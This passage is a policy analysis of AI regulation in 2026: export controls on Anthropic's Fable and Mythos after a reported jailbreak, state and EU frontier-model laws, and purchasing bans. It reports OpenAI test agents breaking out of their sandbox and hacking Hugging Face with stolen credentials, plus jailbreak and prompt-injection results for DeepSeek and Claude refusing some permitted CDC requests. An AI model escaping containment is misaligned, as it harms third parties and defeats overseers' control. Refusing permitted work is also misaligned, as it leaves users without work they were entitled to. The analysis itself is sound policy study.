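On Sunday, June 14, a group led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, published a letter asking Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the controls. It had more than 40 signatures that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and about 100 the next day. Staff of Nvidia, Google and Adobe were among the signatories, who argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that removing Fable would hurt defenders more than attackers. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that they also said Fable's protections had been so aggressive that security professionals were joking about them on launch day.

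Moussouris acknowledged that most of the signatories had not read Amazon's report. Their letter is good evidence of what defenders use these models for, but weaker evidence about the jailbreak.

Some critics argued more broadly that export controls cannot work on software. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, recalls that in the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and gave up once it was clear that nobody could contain published mathematics. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement among 41 countries, added "intrusion software" to its controls in terms so broad that they also covered legitimate security work. Moussouris and other experts spent years negotiating exemptions. Cody concedes that controls on chipmaking machines have slowed China, but argues that those machines are heavy and come from a few manufacturers,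 while a model is a file that anyone can send in seconds.

The comparison with encryption does not quite fit Fable, because the control on Fable was easy to enforce. Its weights were on servers that Anthropic controlled, and the company cut off access worldwide in less than five hours. But the control achieved little, because GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 stayed available and because it also took Fable and Mythos from the Americans who were using them for defence.

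Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both Fable's original safeguards and those Anthropic added later, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgment covered the original safeguards, the government's own testers thought highly of protections that Commerce had treated as inadequate. But this account comes from Anthropic's announcement of the settlement, which is no substitute for a published evaluation. In July, a congresswoman asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, whether the bureau had done its own analysis. He replied that assessment was the job of others in the department, and named CAISI. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. It is unclear from his answers, as reported by S&P Global (2026), whether CAISI had assessed Amazon's technique before June 12. Kessler confirmed that the letter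 went out without an interagency review, which he said it did not need.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic's engineers flew to Washington that weekend and met officials almost daily. Both sides had reason to settle. The order had alarmed allied countries, where hospitals, companies and researchers had already begun to use Fable. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe warned that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the order also undercut the administration's programme to sell American AI abroad.

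On June 26 Lutnick partly relaxed the order. Selected US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure could use Mythos 5 again, and so could their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable, the public version, stayed offline although it had more safeguards. This makes some sense if officials cared more about who was using a model than about its safeguards. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day.

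Lutnick's letter of June 30 lists three commitments by Anthropic, which Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) summarises. The company would look for security risks and address them, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own announcement was more specific. It promised to:

- give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards;
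- tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks;
- provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- work towards a common, voluntary security standard for the industry.

It also began drafting a shared scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

The settlement's immediate fix was a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic admitted that the classifier would also block harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Moussouris had predicted this, writing that nobody could remove the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders, the people the safeguards were supposed to help.

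Commerce reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but gave no criteria and offered no hearing or appeal. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the department under George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the affair illustrated the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. Relations improved, and in September Lutnick said of Anthropic that "they've done what we asked" and that the administration now trusted the company, according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

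### GPT-5.6, the nearest comparison

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the government had asked a US company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI agreed and started the limited release on June 26, the day Mythos 5 became partly available again. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model".

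CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. In early July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, and the company announced a public launch for that Thursday. A White House official objected to the phrase "green light", saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model. But later that month Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in Trump's June executive order.

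The two companies lost similar amounts of time, but the government treated them very differently. Fable and Mythos were unavailable for 18 days, and most of OpenAI's customers waited about two weeks longer than they otherwise might have. Anthropic had to withdraw a product that customers were already using, under threat of criminal penalties, whereas OpenAI delayed a new release. OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with officials since before the Fable shutdown, but Anthropic had also given notice of its launch, so early contact cannot fully explain the difference in treatment.

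### Why the government acted

Officials were paying attention because of Anthropic's warnings. Bessent had been dealing with Mythos since April, and an administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they had not reached Mythos's level. News of a jailbreak would probably not have reached the Treasury secretary in a day if the model had no such reputation. According to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*, some observers blamed Anthropic's marketing for the affair, reasoning that a company that keeps calling its technology dangerous should expect the government to believe it.

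That explanation doesn't fit the dates well. The warning had been public for two months, and in that time the administration approved a list of 111 more organisations, many overseas, for access to Mythos. The explanation doesn't fit GPT-5.6 well either, because OpenAI had let the White House preview that model, and a source attributed the request to what the model could do. So a strong capability can lead officials to restrict a model even if they learn of it privately.

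Amazon's report fits the timing much better, since Lutnick's letter came about a day after Jassy's call. But the report may only have been the final trigger. The Washington Post reported that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, because Anthropic had disclosed that about 50 organisations beyond the approved list had access to Mythos. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* urges some caution about the Post's story, because Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the newspaper and the story made Amazon's role look smaller.

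The evidence that Chinese access was a cause is weaker. One anonymous source told Albergotti that suspicions about a China-linked group were part of the reason, but Anthropic said officials never raised them in their talks about the jailbreak. Lutnick's reference to military intelligence is consistent with such a suspicion, but it could equally be there because officials were looking for a regulation that let them send a letter immediately.

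The earlier dispute with the Pentagon over military use of Anthropic's models may also have influenced the order. Sacks denied any connection, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to remove the company from his department. Kahn also cites an Axios report that the choice of Moussouris as a reviewer had angered officials, who regarded her as a "radical Democrat". If Axios is right, distrust made officials less willing to listen to the technical case, although her politics had no bearing on whether she understood the report she reviewed. Yet the restriction on OpenAI, a company on much better terms with the White House, is hard to explain as part of a feud.

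Most likely, Amazon's report determined when the government acted, and the April warning made the report frightening. Bad relations probably help explain why the dispute ended in an order instead of a quiet repair, though the sources for this are mostly anonymous and have their own interests.

Some documents could settle more of this question. A draft of Lutnick's letter dated before June 9 would show that the controls did not originate with the jailbreak. The NSA's review would show whether its analysts tried Amazon's technique on GPT-5.5 and whether they found anything worse than Amazon did. Correspondence about the launch would show whether anyone in government approved it. The cleanest test would be how officials responded to a similar bypass in a rival's equally capable model. If they gave that company two weeks to fix it and left the model online, the case that they held a grudge against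 Anthropic would be much stronger.

### Whether the order discourages openness

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being transparent with the government about their models, Nolan reported. Anthropic had told officials and the public more about Mythos than it had to, and then lost its best product over results that its competitors' models could match. GPT-5.5, which stayed on the market, had completed UK AISI's simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview. An executive at another company might conclude that it is safer to let someone else be the first to describe a dangerous ability.

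The administration's account suggests the opposite lesson, that Anthropic suffered for resisting while OpenAI, which cooperated, was treated more leniently. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had taken the jailbreak seriously and moved to fix it or pause access. Silence about its models' dangers would not have protected Anthropic from the jailbreak report either, since the researchers who found the bypass worked for Amazon.

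The government's conduct in June gives a developer good reason to brief officials early and do what they ask, but much less reason to publish, because a public warning creates expectations that officials, rivals and investors can later hold against the company. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera praised Anthropic's cooperation but asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered by talking about limiting models, which is a threat to a company whose dangerous model officials already know about.

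Anthropic continued to speak publicly. In its June 30 announcement, it published the comparison with other models and invited outside researchers to submit further jailbreaks of Fable for review. It also called for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers. But it agreed to show the government its reports on malicious use before publishing them.

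## Laws that attach duties to a reported capability

The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models with a private letter. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have instead passed laws that specify in advance what developers must publish, report and do. The three state laws, however, let each developer decide how dangerous a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards.

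### Who is covered and what they owe

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it. With each new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A system card containing this information is enough, so SB 53 legally requires part of what developers already published voluntarily.

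New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy much of SB 53 word for word. New York originally defined large developers by computing power but later switched to revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". The Act describes the resulting duties only briefly, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 fills in the details. The code's safety and security chapter is for the makers of these models. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to show compliance another way.

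| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Who has the fullest duties | Makers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with revenue over $500 million | Same | Same | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations on the EU market |
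| What they publish | Framework; a report with each new model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries, where needed to manage the risk |
| What they send to an authority | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | Same | Same, plus the redacted audit report | Full framework and model report |
| Event that starts the incident deadline | Discovery of a critical safety incident | Facts that support a reasonable belief in one | Same as New York | Awareness of a serious incident |
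| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Same as New York | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who checks | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general can sue | An office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general can sue | Outside auditor, emergency management agency and attorney general | The European Commission's AI Office |

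The three states define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. For a biological weapon, expert-level help from the model is enough, but a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A model that made a mediocre hacker far more dangerous might therefore fall outside the definition, although developers test for that ability too. The EU code covers this case because it also requires signatories to assess the risk that a model helps human attackers.

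### Thresholds that developers write

None of the three states specifies how capable a model must be before it needs extra safeguards. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it defines and assesses its own thresholds and how it applies mitigations based on the results, and then to follow what it wrote. In a committee analysis, the California State Assembly noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. A finding therefore leads to a legal duty to add safeguards only if the developer judges that the model has crossed a threshold in its framework and the framework promises safeguards at that threshold.

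The design of SB 53 was partly a political compromise. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier, tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he signed SB 53 after legislators had softened it in response to industry objections. There is also a practical case for the design, since developers know their models best and a threshold in a statute would go out of date quickly.

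After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended "trust but verify": companies would publish information under clear standards set by policymakers, and outsiders would have robust ways to verify the companies' safety claims. SB 53 requires companies to publish information, but it sets no such standards and does not require anyone outside a company to check its claims. In July 2026, Illinois added a requirement for an annual outside audit, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a shift from transparency to verification.

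A developer can also change its own threshold. All three states let it revise its framework at any time, as long as it publishes and justifies any material modification within 30 days. A regulator challenging a change like Anthropic's rewording of CB-2 would first have to show that the change was material.

The developers with the most specific frameworks take the greatest legal risk under this system, because their violations are the easiest to detect. Outsiders can check a promise to restrict any model that scores above a certain number much more easily than a promise only to consider appropriate measures.

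### Duties to test, report and act

The state laws don't list required evaluations, so a developer has to run a particular test only if its own framework commits it to. The EU Act itself requires evaluation, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

The duty to report results is firmer, and it applies whether or not the model has crossed a threshold. Large developers must also send the state regular confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what developers should disclose about this use. They suggest reporting how long models work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tested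 its models' ability to fool their monitors. They accept that admitting to little oversight could attract regulators' attention, and that publishing only summaries would not remove this risk.

No state law forbids a developer from releasing a dangerous model. The developer has to apply the safeguards in its framework, and if the framework then permits release, the state cannot block it. Signatories of the EU code agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risk acceptable. The Commission can require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market under the Act.

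All three states also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a large developer may not mislead anyone about whether it is following its framework. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time are exempt. The bans apply to a developer that lies about a result but do much less about one that runs a weak test and describes it honestly.

### One cyber result under each law

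Suppose a large developer's framework sets its cyber threshold at taking over a simulated company network in at least half of attempts. The developer has promised to restrict any model that reaches the threshold to vetted users. Its new model succeeds in four out of ten attempts, and in six out of ten after further training.

In California, the developer must publish a summary of the assessment and its result whether the model has four successes or six. With four, it can release the model to everyone. With six, it must apply the restriction it promised, and the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation if it releases the model openly anyway. The developer does not need the state's permission at either score.

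New York's law will work in almost the same way from January, although a repeat violation will carry a penalty of up to $3 million. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, and lets the new office consider additional reporting rules. Neither score triggers the 72-hour deadline, because a test result does not count as an incident.

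Illinois's audit could make the most difference when a result falls just below the threshold. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can see unredacted materials. If the developer promised in its framework to test the model with hacking tools but left them out, the auditor could discover that the four successes came from a weaker test than the public had been led to expect. If the model had succeeded six times, the auditor would check that the developer had restricted access. But the audit covers compliance, so the auditor would have no clear basis for objecting that the threshold was too high. The audit is also annual, so it might take place months after the release. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, although neither can have a financial interest in the other and the payment cannot depend on the findings.

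In the EU, the developer already has all of its duties at four successes, because those duties depend on the computing power used in training. If it has signed the code, it sends the AI Office a report with its results and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. At six successes, the model enters a higher risk tier in the developer's framework, and the developer has to add safeguards until it can justify a release. The developer still writes the tiers, but it has to defend them to an authority that can run its own tests.

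So in the three states, the two extra successes required the developer to do only what it had promised to do at the higher score. In Europe, the AI Office could demand safeguards at either score.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the company's first model to reach "High" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing it without safeguards the framework required at that level.

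*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the safeguards at issue were meant to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI replied that it needed them only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had included this reading in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, and acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. OpenAI said it had found no such autonomy in the model, based on tests and expert judgement.

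The Midas Project doubted that OpenAI could be sure of this, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for autonomous work. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, thought the framework was unambiguous. The Midas Project also argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

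That last argument is strong, because a promise does little to constrain a company that can settle its meaning in the document announcing the model. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks. The good-faith exception may also not protect OpenAI, since it covers statements, and failing to comply with a framework is a separate violation with no such exception. On the other hand, OpenAI could fairly say that it disclosed its interpretation along with the model, and that requiring stronger safeguards makes more sense if the model can act alone for long periods.

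The Midas Project's complaint relied on OpenAI's own "High" rating for the model. If OpenAI had rated the model one level lower, the Midas Project could not have argued that the safeguards were required. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no enforcement action over the release is publicly known.

### An attack that OpenAI did not have to report

A more serious test of SB 53 came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing so. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected their isolated environment to the outside world. They reached the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and got in with stolen credentials and other methods. Mission Local reports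 that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Hugging Face detected and stopped it before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible.

On August 10 Jonathan Snow, of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Most kinds of incident that a developer must report involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. In the remaining kind, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

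KQED reports that the law also expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI ran. The law's text is less clear. It excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, not escape. The state might have argued that the breakout was reportable, but it would still have had to prove deception and a material increase in catastrophic risk.

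New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, so their 72-hour deadlines would probably not have helped. The EU code appears to cover more, because it requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days even if nobody is hurt.

The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues from other states told OpenAI in an August 3 letter that it might have violated older laws on consumer protection and data privacy. They also asked it to stop all internal evaluations that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it could run them safely. Their concern was reasonable, since the test had harmed another company, but stopping these evaluations would have left OpenAI with no direct way to measure one of the abilities its framework is supposed to track. None of the signatories came from California, New York or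 Illinois, the states whose laws rely on such frameworks.

California opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI on September 29, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued in November. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of inadequate safeguards and of obstructing his investigation. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and does not mention SB 53. But unfair competition law lets the state sue over breaches of other statutes, so the state could still rely on SB 53. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI failed to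 follow its own internal policies.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta says the company has otherwise supplied little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI had published its own account of the Hugging Face attack in July, acknowledging a need for better monitoring and stronger protections during tests. A spokesperson told Bloomberg at the time that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. No court has yet decided whether Bonta's allegations are true.

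Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, and he cites the company's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks over nearly a decade. A published finding can therefore create legal risk even where no statute attaches a duty to it, because it helps prove what the company knew. Keeping its results private would not protect a developer from this argument, since internal records can be subpoenaed too.

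### Enforcement in Europe

On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine makers of general-purpose models. Through the AI Office, it can now demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and penalise a company that refuses. It can act against a company that has not signed the code, because the duties come from the Act. The Office does not have to announce its requests for information, so outsiders may learn of an inquiry only when it is well advanced.

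A 3% fine would be far larger than any penalty in the state laws. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York. That gives developers a much stronger reason to take the European duties seriously, but it also makes it riskier to give the AI Office a result that it might judge more severely than the company did.

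### Three proposals to let the US government block a model

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three proposals that members of Congress put forward in late 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations. They would also let the government stop a model it considered dangerous, so the developer would no longer have the final decision. Trump's executive order in June expressly did not create that power.

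Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. If a test were inconclusive, the developer could not release the model until officials were satisfied. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also allow the government to block a model, but it sets no binding federal safety standards, so developers would have less idea in advance which results would be acceptable.

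The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, making it harder for developers to run weak tests or leave out bad results. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, and would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

None of the three proposals had become law by December 4, 2026. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. All three would leave stronger state laws in place, so developers could face both a federal decision on release and the states' reporting duties.

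## Test results and government purchasing bans

Officials who lack the power to block a model can still refuse to buy it. They can cite a published evaluation as the reason for a purchasing ban, or cite one later to support a ban already in place. They can also make testing a condition of sale. Since the start of 2025, governments have excluded two prominent developers, DeepSeek and Anthropic, and the dates and stated reasons indicate how much test results influenced those decisions.

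### DeepSeek's bans came before the tests

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model on January 20, 2025. R1 rivalled the best American reasoning models, and anyone could download it. Governments began restricting DeepSeek within two weeks.

| Date in 2025 | Decision | Main reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|
| January 30 | Italy's privacy regulator blocked the app from processing Italians' data | Too little information about how the company handled the data |
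| January 31 | Texas became the first US state to ban it from government devices | Data collection for the Chinese state |
| January 31 | Taiwan told public bodies not to use it | Leaks of information to China |
| February 4 | Australia ordered it off government devices | National security |
| February 10 | New York banned it from state devices | Foreign surveillance and censorship |
| February 11 | Virginia did the same | Security of state data |

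Officials mostly worried about where users' data went and who in China could read it. Both depend on the company and its servers, and hardly at all on what the model can do.

In a ChinaTalk podcast interview published on February 5, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said DeepSeek had done worse than basically any other model the company had tested for biological weapons risks. Anthropic tests whether models will produce information about these weapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks, and Amodei said DeepSeek had nothing to block such answers. He gave no score and did not say which DeepSeek model he meant. He also said he did not think DeepSeek's current models were dangerous in this way yet. Texas, Taiwan and Australia had already banned government use of DeepSeek. New York and Virginia did so within a week of the interview, but they cited risks to data and, in New York's case, censorship.

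CAISI published its evaluation on September 30, eight months after the first bans. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. The American models did better on nearly all the benchmarks. DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American ones.

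The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tested whether an attacker could hijack an AI agent by planting instructions in material it reads, such as an email. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow the planted instructions than agents built on the American models. Under a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

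These results gave agencies a new reason to ban DeepSeek. An agency could keep its data away from China by running a downloaded copy of the model on its own servers, but the copy would be just as easy to hijack. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the evaluation to warn that relying on such models was "dangerous and shortsighted" (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). His department also promotes American AI, so it was not a neutral tester. Still, its choice of benchmarks alone is unlikely to explain a gap between 94% and 8%.

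CAISI later tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks, two of which used problems that developers could not have trained on. NIST called V4 the most capable Chinese model to date across the areas tested. V4 almost matched the American models in mathematics, scoring 97% on one competition-style test, compared with 100% for GPT-5.5. It solved 32% of a set of hacking problems, while GPT-5.5 solved 71% and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 46%.

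A high hacking score is a warning in a system card, but in its comparison CAISI counts it in a model's favour and treats DeepSeek's low score as one of its shortcomings. A developer that played down its model's cyber abilities would therefore look worse to a government buyer who read the results as CAISI does.

Federal lawmakers have focused on who made a model. In February 2025, members of the House introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced that June, would require a federal council to list AI made in countries such as China and Russia, and would bar agencies from buying it, with exceptions for purposes such as research. In December 2025, Congress used the annual defence act to require the Pentagon to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or by High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it. Members could have read CAISI's evaluation before voting on the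 defence act, and it may have strengthened their case. But none of the three measures depends on test results, so better scores would not exempt DeepSeek.

DeepSeek's experience also cannot show that governments punish candour, because Anthropic and CAISI produced the damaging results, not DeepSeek.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude models, made by the American company Anthropic, since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts the history. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always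 prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave up most of the company's restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. He told officials that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data on Americans. He wrote that Anthropic based its proposals on its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes".

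Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Amodei's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic did not accept the new term within three days, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier to protect its systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

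The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company that did business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that he had no legal basis for the ban on commercial dealings. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

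Civilian agencies quickly moved to stop using Anthropic's models. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's central purchasing, suspended them on its AI platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. The Treasury, the State Department, Homeland Security, the Energy Department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Housing Finance Agency also issued orders to stop using it. Five more agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, took steps that Lin did not consider final. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns. Anthropic estimated that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the measures stood.

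### What the Pentagon relied on

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the four-page risk assessment and dated it March 2, three days after Hegseth had announced the designation. He objected to Anthropic's restrictive terms, said it had sought an approval role in operations, and accused it of fighting the negotiation through the press. He also complained that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Based on media reports in the court record, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies that operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

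Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. Anthropic gave the California court evidence that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government did not dispute this, but its lawyers argued that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model.

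The Pentagon's stated reasons did not include a system card, a dangerous-capability evaluation or any other test result that Anthropic had published. Officials did use some of what the company had said and done in public:

- The government's record includes a long essay on AI risks that Amodei published in January and an interview he gave to the New York Times in February. Both discussed policy on surveillance and autonomous weapons.
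- On CNBC, Michael objected to Claude's "constitution", a document in which Anthropic describes the values and conduct it wants the model to have. As Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk* reports, he complained of a "policy preference that is baked into the model".
- Government lawyers cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The agency was using the commercial version, which has stronger safeguards, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

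The constitution is the best evidence that openness hurt Anthropic here, because publishing it allowed Michael to quote it. But it states how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and is not a finding about the harm Claude could help someone do. The CDC incident shows a drawback of safeguards, and the agency would have encountered the refusals even if Anthropic had not described its safeguards in a system card.

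At a hearing on July 30, a government lawyer also tried to show that the designation was not a punishment for speech. He said the Pentagon had known about Anthropic's earlier statements about safety and kept working with the company anyway, according to Parloff's live coverage in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). If he was right, Anthropic's candour about AI risks had not lost it any Pentagon business before the contract dispute. Anthropic's lawyer cited the same history and asked why restrictions that the Pentagon had accepted for years should suddenly make the company a security threat.

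### Two courts reached opposite conclusions

On August 27, Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair hearing. She also found that the first statute, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, did not apply to Anthropic. A supplier that argues openly about contract terms is not behaving like a saboteur. Lin doubted that Hegseth believed Anthropic was a saboteur, since he had threatened days earlier to treat Claude as essential to national security. Michael had also emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

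The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can review its use. In April that court declined to suspend the designation. It said Anthropic's refusal had prompted the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

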